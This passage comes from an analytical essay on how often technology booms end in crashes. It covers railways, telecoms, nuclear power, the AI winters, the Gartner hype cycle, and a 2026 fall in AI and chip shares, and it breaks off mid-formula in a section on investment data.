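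Nuclear output kept rising long after orders stopped, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started. It rose a further 30 per cent in the 1990s with very few new plants, mostly because operators kept the existing ones running for more of the year. Anyone judging the industry by its output would have noticed the stall more than ten years late.

Nuclear power also differs from railways and fibre in that American nuclear electricity became much more expensive, while the other two technologies got cheaper to use during and after their busts. Rising costs weakened the case for building reactors, whereas fibre improved every year even though investors had paid too much for it. The problem varied by country, and France kept building and was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990.

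### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

Four cases are too few to show how often booms end badly. The most careful estimate comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019). The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. He argues that after a large rise, shares do not on average earn unusually low returns.

Greenwood and colleagues searched American data from 1926 to 2014 for industries with at least ten listed companies in which share prices had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude rebounds from slumps, they also required prices to have risen by at least 50 per cent over five years. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent from a peak within the next two years.

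They found 40 such episodes since 1928, and 21 of them crashed. They then repeated the exercise with 107 episodes in 31 other countries, mostly since the mid-1990s, and 53 of those crashed. These figures come from the paper's 2017 revision:

| Rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market | US industries that then crashed | Foreign sectors that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any (all industries and dates) | 14 per cent | 24 per cent |
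| At least 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 36 per cent |
| At least 100 per cent | 53 per cent (of 40) | 50 per cent (of 107) |
| At least 150 per cent | 80 per cent (of 15) | 67 per cent (of 51) |

Fama was still right about average returns. The American industries that crashed lost an average of 42 per cent over two years, while those that did not crash gained 46 per cent, so the average over all 40 was about zero. Health shares were among those that did not crash. They doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65 per cent a year for another three years.

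Timing the peak was no easier. In the episodes that crashed, prices rose by a further 30 per cent on average before the peak, which came about half a year after the industry first met the definition. Some other signs helped distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not. A crash was more likely if prices had become more volatile or had risen abruptly, if companies were issuing a lot of new shares, or if newer companies' shares had risen more than those of older companies. Sales growth did not help distinguish them in the American data.

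The 53 per cent is an imprecise estimate. Even if the 40 episodes were independent, the range of uncertainty would be about 37 to 68 per cent. They were not independent, because four were parts of the dot-com boom and several others belonged to the boom of the late 1920s. The episodes also include coal, precious metals and airlines, so the result is a base rate for steep rises in share prices generally, not for new technologies.

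*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), an investment newsletter article, summarises Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. Gildea found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, such as a network or new factories, and three in four of these ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s.

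The newsletter article does not define a boom or a bust, and these definitions could change the result a lot. In Greenwood and colleagues' study, the crash rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent when the threshold is raised from a 50 per cent rise to a 150 per cent rise. If Gildea identified booms partly by how badly they ended, three in four would be too high. That rate also applies only once a large buildout is under way. There were about 150 busts among nearly 800 technologies, so at most one in five new technologies led to a bust.

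A third count is close to Gildea's. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which found that 37, or 73 per cent, led to bubbles. The two lists probably share many of the best-known cases, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

### A bust without any mistake by investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a model in which share prices rise and collapse even though every investor is rational and makes the best use of the available information. A bust alone therefore does not show that investors were foolish.

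In the model, an economy runs on an old technology when a new one appears. Switching would change the productivity of capital by an unknown amount, which could be positive or negative. It would be rash to convert the whole economy at once, so a few small companies try the technology first, and everyone learns from their results. The economy then switches if the expected gain is at least

−ln(1 − κ)/*A* + ½ · (γ − 1) · *A* · *s*²

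Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting to the new technology, γ measures how strongly people dislike risk, *s* is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and *A* increases with the time left to use the technology. Pástor and Veronesi set κ at 0.1 and γ at 4. If *A* is 5 and the uncertainty is 4 percentage points, the expected gain must be at least 3.3 percentage points. Once learning has halved the uncertainty, the expected gain must be at least 2.4 percentage points.

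Share prices rise and fall because the risk changes. At first, a failure of the technology would hurt only the few companies that use it. Investors can protect themselves by holding other shares, so they demand little extra return for this risk. As good results come in, the whole economy becomes more likely to depend on the technology. A disappointment would then reduce everyone's wealth at once, and diversifying wouldn't protect investors. They start to demand a higher return, which means paying less for the same expected profits.

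A simple formula for share prices shows how strong this effect can be. If dividends grow at a steady rate, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. With growth of 4 per cent and a required return of 6 per cent, the share is worth 50 times next year's dividend. If the required return rises to 8 per cent, that multiple falls to 25. Even if good news about the technology raises dividends by half at the same time, the price falls by a quarter.

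Stock prices rise while the good news outweighs the higher risk, then fall once it no longer does. They can fall just as the technology succeeds. Old companies lose value too, but less.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with the internet boom, using the Nasdaq to represent the new economy and the other main American exchanges to represent the old one. The Nasdaq's beta, which measures how strongly it moved with those other shares, rose from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002, as the model predicts. Its volatility also rose steeply, and American productivity growth increased after 2002. They concluded that large-scale adoption of the internet was certain by about October 2002.

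The fit is impressive, but that date comes from the same share prices the model is supposed to explain. The productivity figures are more independent evidence, though many other things affect productivity. In the model's typical simulation of a fast revolution, the value of new companies rises fivefold and then halves. The Nasdaq rose fourfold between 1996 and 2000 and then lost all of that gain, a larger fall than in the simulation.

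British railways are a tougher test of Pástor and Veronesi's model, which was not designed with them in mind. In *The Greatest Bubble in History*, Campbell and Turner (2010) built a daily index of railway shares for 1843 to 1850. They checked whether a higher required return, caused by the growing likelihood of large-scale adoption, could explain the rise and fall, and found little evidence that it did. In a separate paper, Campbell found that differences in dividends, growth and risk explained the differences in share prices in every week, for railways and other companies alike. He concludes that a bubble was not responsible. But this method only tests whether investors valued railway dividends the same way as other companies' dividends, not whether they were right to expect the railway dividends to last.

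Pástor and Veronesi date the large-scale adoption of American railroads to around 1857, when railroad shares fell after their beta had been rising. But a financial panic hit the United States that year, which could explain much of the fall. And if adoption was settled by 1857, their model doesn't explain the much larger railroad bust of 1873, or the one of 1893.

The findings of Greenwood and colleagues also fit poorly with the rising-risk explanation. In the model, no one can predict the fall, and investors who take on more risk can expect a higher return. In their data, industries whose prices had become more volatile tended to earn lower returns afterwards. They don't claim to have disproved that markets are efficient, and 40 episodes are too few to do so, but rising risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

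### Building ahead of demand

Chancellor's explanation starts with competition. He argues that a promising technology attracts far more companies and money than can earn a return. He estimates that the United States once had about 2,000 car companies. General Motors, one of the winners, was largely a merger of failing car makers and needed new capital twice. Henry Ford succeeded only on about his third attempt. Chancellor says aircraft makers had much the same experience.

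Infrastructure makes this worse, because it takes years to build and its owners cannot get their money back by closing it. Several companies see the same unmet demand, and each builds a network to serve it. The networks open at about the same time, with far more combined capacity than customers need. Each owner then cuts prices, because any price above the running cost is better than leaving the network idle.

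Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 8 per cent to build a network that costs $30 million a year to run. It expects annual revenue of $130 million, which would cover the running costs and the $80 million of interest. Competition then cuts the revenue to $65 million. The network still earns $35 million more than it costs to run, so it is worth keeping open, but the company can't pay its lenders. Someone else buys the network for $300 million and earns almost 12 per cent a year on that price. The first investors lose most of their money, while customers pay half as much for the same service.

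This is how a useful technology can ruin the people who fund it and still stay in use. The network keeps running only if revenue at the lower price covers its running costs. Otherwise the owner would close it, and lenders would get back only the scrap value.

American telecoms fit this account well. By Odlyzko's figures, transmission capacity grew about 25 times as much as demand between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Demand would have taken more than four and a half years to catch up if it had doubled every year, and about seven years at the decade's average rate of internet traffic growth. Few companies with large debts can wait that long. The sharp fall in bandwidth prices and the bankruptcies of network operators also fit the account. Pástor and Veronesi's model has neither debt nor competition between network owners, so it can't explain why the operators went bankrupt.

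Overbuilding explains share prices less fully. Railway shares in Britain started falling in 1845, several years before most of the new lines opened. Investors may have seen the glut coming, but it is unclear why they didn't see it a few months earlier. Both accounts can be partly true, since investors may demand higher returns as a technology spreads, and companies may also build too much. Overbuilding is more useful to forecasters because they can measure capacity, sales and debt during a boom, but can observe the likelihood of large-scale adoption only indirectly.

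### Which booms get counted

Every estimate so far depends on which booms someone included, and people are more likely to remember booms that crashed. Suppose that 40 out of 100 booms crash and the other 60 fade quietly. If historians later recall 90 per cent of the crashes but only 30 per cent of the other booms, their list will have 36 crashes and 18 other booms, a crash rate of 67 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

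A different bias affects the claim that technology keeps improving after a bust. It draws on technologies such as railways, electricity and the internet, which are famous because they succeeded. Dowd describes what he calls a reliable pattern, in which cheap infrastructure left over from a bust fuels the next wave of growth, but his examples of American railroads, the electric utilities of the 1920s and telecom fibre are all technologies that succeeded. Canals are an obvious omission. Swedroe notes that the American canal boom of the 1830s and 1840s left several states unable to pay the interest on their debts. The canals survived the bust, but railroads soon took over much of their traffic, so there was no long recovery in which cheap canals carried more and more goods. Perez's five technological revolutions, from which she derives her phases of installation and deployment, have the same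 bias.

Greenwood and colleagues deal best with the first bias because they chose episodes only by how much prices had already risen, so industries that kept rising had the same chance of being included as those that crashed. Their study helps less with the second bias because it leaves out technologies that never had ten listed companies and those funded by private investors. Their data also cover only share prices and sales, not what a technology could do.

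By contrast, a 2025 study by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, described in Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, covers only "boom-bust" shares in the United States since 1980. These shares had more than doubled and then fallen by at least 50 per cent within two years. The sample is useful for studying how long busts take to arrive, but it can't show how likely a crash is, because every share in it crashed by definition.

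The count of 37 bubbles among 51 innovations appears to come from research that Alina and Sorin Sorescu led on 175 years of data. In Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, Alina Sorescu criticises other researchers for identifying bubbles with hindsight and rarely using a formal statistical test. A test prevents people from calling any fall in prices a bubble, but it does not remove hindsight from the choice of the 51 innovations, because people usually recognise an innovation as important only after it has spread.

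Gildea's list of nearly 800 technologies is much longer and should include more failures and more obscure successes. Requiring a physical buildout also makes failures easier to find, because tracks and factories leave records even when their owners go bankrupt. But eighteenth- and nineteenth-century records are likely to be better for technologies that lasted and for booms that ruined enough people to attract attention.

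Selection is central to Pástor and Veronesi's theory. They simulated 50,000 histories of a new technology, and across all of them investors earned, on average, the returns they had expected. Share prices rose and fell in the histories where the economy adopted the technology, because adoption requires a run of good news followed by a rise in risk that affects everyone. A historian who studies only successful technologies would therefore see a bubble almost every time, even though investors at the start had no reason to expect one. Pástor and Veronesi's two real cases, the internet and the railroads, both succeeded, so they cannot show whether share prices behave differently when a technology fails.

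## The AI winters and the hype cycle

AI has had its own busts, and some of its ideas recovered while others never did. Most histories count two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. They had different causes, and some people dispute whether the first one happened at all.

### Cuts in the 1960s and 1970s

The first large funding cut was in machine translation. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded research on it for about a decade, mainly to read Russian documents. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the work. As Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*, the committee's 1966 report found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days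 to deliver a document, largely because people had to correct its output, while outside contractors could deliver one in as little as 65.

The National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the committee's report, puts government spending at about $20 million over ten years. The appendix, *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, gives a total of $19,806,696, including $11.9 million from the Department of Defense. Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12–13 million, since perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's grants went to computer equipment.

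Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, though Nelson (1967) still found work under way at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Funding had been unsteady even before the report. Georgetown's translation project received none after 1963, and the Air Force's yearly spending rose from $0.6 million in 1963 to $2 million in 1964, then fell to $0.7 million in 1965.

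In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI. He delivered it in 1972, and the council published it as the *Lighthill Report* the next year, with comments from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots. He found respectable but disappointing progress in the first two and saw little reason to fund the third.

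His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, looking six steps ahead means checking a million sequences, and looking nine ahead means checking a billion. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Programs did well only when people built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow problem, as with Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

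*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill beforehand, so the review was less independent than it seemed. According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), researchers at Edinburgh, the main British centre, were also quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, objected that most AI researchers would not recognise their work in Lighthill's categories. The British academic establishment nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a new government programme began in the early 1980s.

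American funding changed for a different reason. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress worried about the military's influence on universities, and in 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (called ARPA until 1972), from funding work without a direct military purpose. DARPA had been the main funder of the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. The size of the cuts in both countries is uncertain because histories of the period seldom give totals.

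The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that these events amounted to a winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, the main American computing society. SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent over the nine years.

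Membership measures interest rather than funding, though, and researchers who lose their grants can remain members. The figures are good evidence that the whole field did not collapse, but they provide little evidence about Britain or the few laboratories that had depended on DARPA. The 1970s are better described as a series of local cuts than as a general bust.

### The boom and bust of the 1980s

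The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, tested them on known cases and corrected the ones that led to mistakes. The best-known system, XCON, started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into detailed manufacturing plans. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to another of Haigh's columns, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

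Government spending added to the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers suited to logical reasoning. The Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum, who co-founded three AI companies, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them unless they spent heavily too. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade, though only part of that went to AI.

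Expert systems disappointed buyers because the rules needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Even at $150,000 each per year, they would have cost about $9 million, so DEC could still have saved much more than it spent. A company with much smaller savings could not have afforded such a team, and few had the skills in-house. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which start-ups also brought from research laboratories to market at about the same time. Databases became standard in business, so the bust had more to do with the product than with a general slump in computing.

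Lisp machines failed for a different reason. They were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language used in much AI research. Ordinary workstations became good enough to run the same programs for less money, so progress in computing directly caused a bust in AI companies. Symbolics, one of the two Lisp machine manufacturers that came out of MIT, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. A finance company bought its assets two years later for about $535,000, and shareholders got nothing.

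DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical work. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 at a cost of roughly $400 million. It had produced working parallel computers for logical reasoning, but cheaper standard machines had again caught up with them, and industry showed little interest. The project's failure can't have caused the American decline, which began about five years before the project ended.

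Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Total attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. This retreat was much broader than the cuts of the 1970s, though not worldwide, since South Korea's AI funding rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described most of the coming AI winter. He imagined a worst case five years ahead in which the Fifth Generation project went nowhere, DARPA's vehicles failed, start-ups closed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. He called this scenario unlikely, so it was a warning rather than a forecast. He had no cycle to extrapolate, but he had noticed that researchers were promising much more than their systems could do.

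### What happened to the technology

Several measures of performance kept improving through both periods. The chess figures below are approximate ratings on the scale that players use, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three of every four possible points in their games.

| Measure | Around the 1970s | From the late 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest chess program | 1,500 in 1967, 2,000 in 1977 | 2,550 in 1988; beat a world champion rated about 2,800 in 1997 |
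| Speech recognition | 1,000-word vocabulary in 1976 | Errors on recorded phone calls: 43 per cent of words in 1995, 19 per cent in 2000 |
| Transistors on an Intel processor | 2,300 in 1971, 29,000 in 1978 | 1.2 million in 1989, 42 million in 2000 |

Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year from 1967 to 1977 and from 1977 to 1988. The pace after that is harder to measure because Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played too few games for a reliable rating. The steady gain fits Lighthill's point about combinatorial explosion, since computers became exponentially faster but could look only a few more moves ahead each decade.

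Transistor counts doubled about every two years in both periods. The two later processors cost roughly the same at launch, so the price of a transistor fell about as fast as the count rose. Chip makers sold to the whole computer industry, and AI was a small part of that market, so losing AI business made little difference to them.

Speech recognition improved after researchers switched to statistical methods. In the 1970s, most of the field thought a program had to understand a sentence to transcribe it reliably. A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead estimated which words were likely to follow one another, training its model on about 100 million words of legal documents. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, the group had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984, but a mainframe needed a whole night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, home computers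 could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful.

Progress on recorded phone calls later slowed. The error rate halved in a little over four years after 1995, but fell only from 19 to 15 per cent between 2000 and 2004, and took about another decade to halve again. The slowdown began around the time AI conferences had stopped shrinking, so lost funding is an unlikely explanation. The statistical methods of the time were probably running out of easy gains, and neural networks later sped progress up again.

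Researchers also published many of the methods behind today's AI in those years. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it in 1989 to train a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Researchers introduced two of the basic methods of reinforcement learning in 1988 and 1989, and by 1992 a program trained this way played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans.

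In 1972 Lighthill thought reading handwriting was completely out of reach. By 1996 the manufacturer NCR was putting Bell Labs' digit recognition into machines that read cheques. His judgement of what programs could do at the time was fair, but he was wrong to extend it to later programs.

Much of this work continued because it did not depend on being called AI. IBM and Bell Labs had commercial reasons to pay for it, and the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied training data. Researchers often described their field as pattern recognition or machine learning. DARPA also kept supporting speech recognition while its other AI projects disappointed. Because this work had funding, its successes are weak evidence that a technology can advance without money.

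Other lines of research did slow or stop. American machine translation lost its funders, expert systems stopped spreading under that name, and DARPA's self-driving vehicle never reached its goals, although a related project at Carnegie Mellon continued. Efforts to give machines common sense by writing down facts went on for decades without the promised result. Neural networks had their own period of neglect, which did not coincide with either winter. Most AI researchers dropped them after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969, and the approach remained marginal through the boom of the 1980s.

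Nobody can observe how much faster AI would have advanced with steady funding. Haigh notes that grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers and may have delayed some ideas. He also argues that losing faith in the dominant approach made room for new ones. People remember backpropagation and convolutional networks because they eventually worked, but many more methods from those years led nowhere.

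### The Gartner hype cycle

In 1995, the research and advisory firm Gartner introduced its hype cycle, a chart that plots expectations of a technology against time. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise slowly to a plateau of productive use. Gartner places dozens of technologies on such charts every year. The hype cycle is not a precise guide to share prices or technical performance, and the length of each stage varies.

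Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, uses the hype cycle to explain the present mood about AI and adds that different AI tools are at different stages. That qualification is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. Chatbots disappointing while AI agents boom would be consistent with it, and so would the reverse.

Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer raised a more basic problem in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010). The curve combines a bell-shaped curve for excitement with an S-curve for the technology's maturity, and the two need not have the timing that the chart assumes. If a technology matures while excitement is still fading, its gains can fill in the trough, and if it never matures, there is no recovery. They also followed technologies through successive Gartner charts and found that many did not move along the curve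 as predicted.

Dedehayir and Steinert reached a similar conclusion in their review *The hype cycle model* (2016), after looking for evidence in Gartner's own records and finding inconsistencies. They thought peaks and disappointments were worth studying, but that researchers might do better to look for them within existing models of how technologies develop.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the more than 200 technologies that appeared, about 50 stayed on the charts for only one year, and only a handful followed anything like the full hype cycle. Some important technologies appeared late or never.

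The charts are an imperfect test of the cycle because they record where Gartner's analysts placed each technology, not measured expectations. A technology can drop off a chart because an analyst renamed it or moved it to a more specialised one, which would make the record look more chaotic than reality. These problems also mean that the charts can't serve as evidence for the cycle.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, disappointment and then widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment never recover. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half fall into the trough, since the fifth that recover are four in ten of those that fall. Many others reach wide use without a slump. These proportions are rough, because someone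 had to decide what counted as a breakthrough and how deep a trough had to be.

AI's history fits the hype cycle only if "AI" counts as a single technology. Interest peaked in the 1980s with systems built mostly on hand-written rules, fell for more than a decade, and then recovered with systems built mostly on neural networks. Expert systems never regained their prominence, although companies kept using similar rules in the 1990s under names such as "business logic". A prediction that AI would recover after 1987 would have been right, but it would not have helped anyone choose which kind of AI to back.

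### A study of 914 AI companies

A study by the Chinese media account Beating follows the separate booms within AI in much more detail. Huxiu published it in December 2026 as *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew"). The researchers found companies in industry rankings, stock exchange listings, databases of failed firms and research reports. They sorted them into fifteen successive themes, from expert systems and Lisp machines to self-driving cars, large language models and robots. Their database has 1,742 funding rounds and valuations and draws on 4,899 sources.

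The researchers found that investors often abandon a theme within AI but rarely abandon AI as a whole. In 14 of the 84 cases where they could compare a theme's funding with the previous year's, it had fallen by more than half. For example, companies that automate office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Total private investment in AI, as counted by Stanford University's AI Index, fell by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023 and then more than tripled by 2025. It has not fallen by more than 22 per cent in any single year since 2013. The researchers consider the late 1980s the only time that money and people left AI together.

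Funding for some themes recovered after a slump. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, all in 2025 dollars. The second wave of funding was much more concentrated. Cruise, the largest recipient between 2016 and 2021, took 23 per cent of the money, while Waymo took 68 per cent between 2024 and 2026. In the researchers' view, the first wave was expensive but showed later investors which companies to back.

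The figures fit investors moving money from one theme to another, but they also fit separate groups of investors arriving and leaving at different times. The researchers added up funding by theme and year, and the published results don't trace individual investors between themes. Total funding would also fluctuate less than funding for each theme even if no money moved between them. If fifteen themes of equal size each varied independently by 50 per cent a year, their total would vary by only about 13 per cent.

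The yearly totals also begin in 2013, so they contain one moderate downturn and no winter. They are incomplete for China, where the AI Index misses much of the investment by state funds. The theme figures rest on an average of fewer than two funding or valuation records per company, so one large deal can change a theme's result for the year. Companies drawn from rankings and reports are more prominent than a typical start-up.

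Former staff carried some of the value of one theme into the next. Depending on the period, 60 to 83 per cent of the companies in the database that had closed, been sold or otherwise exited became part of another company. The earliest group has only 25 companies, so it is uncertain whether that share is stable over the long run. Among founders of Chinese robotics companies, 29 per cent came from firms in the previous wave, especially self-driving firms. The figure was only 8.5 per cent for founders of leading American AI laboratories, who more often came from other leading laboratories or large technology firms.

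The study's other main result concerns 239 public promises and predictions with a stated target year, the earliest from 1958. The researchers list 13 that came true on time, 5 that came true late, 17 that came true in part and 89 that have not come true. They report that about 10 per cent came true on time, which matches 13 out of these 124. The other 115 were presumably not yet due or could not be judged.

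Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, and 95 concern self-driving vehicles. Musk's share doesn't explain the poor result, because he made 5 of the 13 promises that came true on time, slightly more than his share of the total. Self-driving may explain part of it, because only 6 of its 95 promises had come true. The collection probably leans towards bold and memorable claims, as people rarely record a modest promise that a company kept. The 10 per cent therefore applies to prominent public deadlines and would be too low for ordinary product plans.

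The researchers also suggest that something promised in three years may take ten or more, because the unfulfilled promises have already run for a median of 3.7 times the period originally allowed. But this median excludes every promise that came true, and it rises each year whether or not the technology gets closer. The five late successes took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised, which is a better measure of delay but a very small sample. One of the oldest predictions, made by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell in 1958, was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It came true, but only after thirty-nine years.

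## The 2026 fall in AI shares and its possible effect on AI progress

The bust of the late 1980s mostly hurt small companies, such as the makers of Lisp machines, whereas in 2026 shares fell at some of the largest companies in the world.

### The fall from June to December

The Philadelphia index of chip makers peaked in June. By mid-July, according to Outlook Business' *AI Rally Loses Steam* (2026), Nvidia was 11 per cent below its recent peak and the memory maker Micron about 20 per cent below. Micron had risen by nearly 244 per cent earlier in the year, so anyone who had held its shares since January still had a large gain.

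The worst day was 5 November, when the index fell by about 12 per cent, its largest daily loss since March 2020. *Bloodletting in Semiconductor Stocks* (Richter, 2026) put the index 38 per cent below its June high. The Nasdaq composite lost 5.5 per cent and the broader S&P 500 4.4 per cent, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*. Investors feared that expensive borrowing would slow data centre construction. The Democrats had also won the midterm elections two days earlier, which raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in construction.

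By late November the index had fallen more than 40 per cent from its peak, enough to count as a crash in the study by Greenwood and colleagues. Many of the losses reversed very recent gains. Shares in the memory maker SanDisk, for example, rose from $781 in early April to $2,354 in late June, then fell to $806 on 5 November. In early December the index was still well up for the year.

Nvidia's shares peaked later, in October. They closed at $138.81 on 4 December, 43 per cent below the 12-month high of $243.37 given in International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Some of the fall had little to do with demand for chips. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The shares rose 31.5 per cent that day but lost much of the gain within two days. Nvidia's share price was therefore a poor guide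 to what investors thought of AI during those weeks.

While AI shares were falling, Anthropic held the largest stock market listing on record. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day but had dropped below $83 by 24 November.

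Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after shares fell on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At the listing price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Investors had become warier, but they still gave Anthropic more money than any company had raised in a listing before.

Professional investors had become much more doubtful about the spending. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between 6 and 12 November. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that a record 38 per cent thought companies were investing too much. More than half expected at least one "hyperscaler", an operator of very large cloud data centres, to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The fund managers most often named hyperscalers' bonds as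 the most likely source of the next credit crisis, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

The survey began the day after the crash and ended before Nvidia's results and Anthropic's listing, so the answers may partly reflect a bad week for shares. Other forecasters were more optimistic. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise by 17 per cent over the next 12 months.

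### Revenue and capability

The investor David Cahn argues that the fundamentals of AI improved while the markets fell. Much of the revenue data supports him. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. It expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and more than it had earned in the first half of 2026. METR also found no general plateau in AI capability in its November assessment.

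Nvidia's revenue is weaker support for Cahn than it looks, because it comes largely from the spending that investors doubt. In American telecoms, equipment makers also reported strong sales until their customers ran out of money. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because it comes from companies that use AI. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over 12 months, up from about 1,500 in 2025. But Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Goldman Sachs expects 2030 to be the first year in which it generates more cash than it spends.

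OpenAI's revenue is the main evidence against Cahn. According to *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026), an article on a German share-trading site, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. This was nearly 20 per cent below its target for the quarter and hardly higher than in September. The newspaper blamed a weak launch for the GPT-6.2 model and competition from Anthropic. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI is private and does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot check these figures.

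On 4 December, after the report came out, shares in the companies most exposed to OpenAI fell most. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, lost 12.2 per cent. Oracle, which may depend on OpenAI for about half of its order backlog, lost 9.4 per cent. Meta hardly moved, and Anthropic rose 4.1 per cent to a record high. Investors were at least partly moving money between AI companies, though Nvidia and two other large chip makers each lost about 8 per cent.

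### What the spending assumes about AI

Whether revenue is high enough depends on how much the companies are spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
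|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (billions of dollars) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US output (per cent) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The late-1990s telecom boom peaked at about 1.5 per cent of output by a similar measure. The comparison is rough, because the companies also spend abroad and on things like warehouses. None of the five had issued formal guidance for 2027, so the Wachters estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and other company statements.

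They then ask how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending. In their model, a sector's output is

*Y* = *z*^(1−α) · *K*^α

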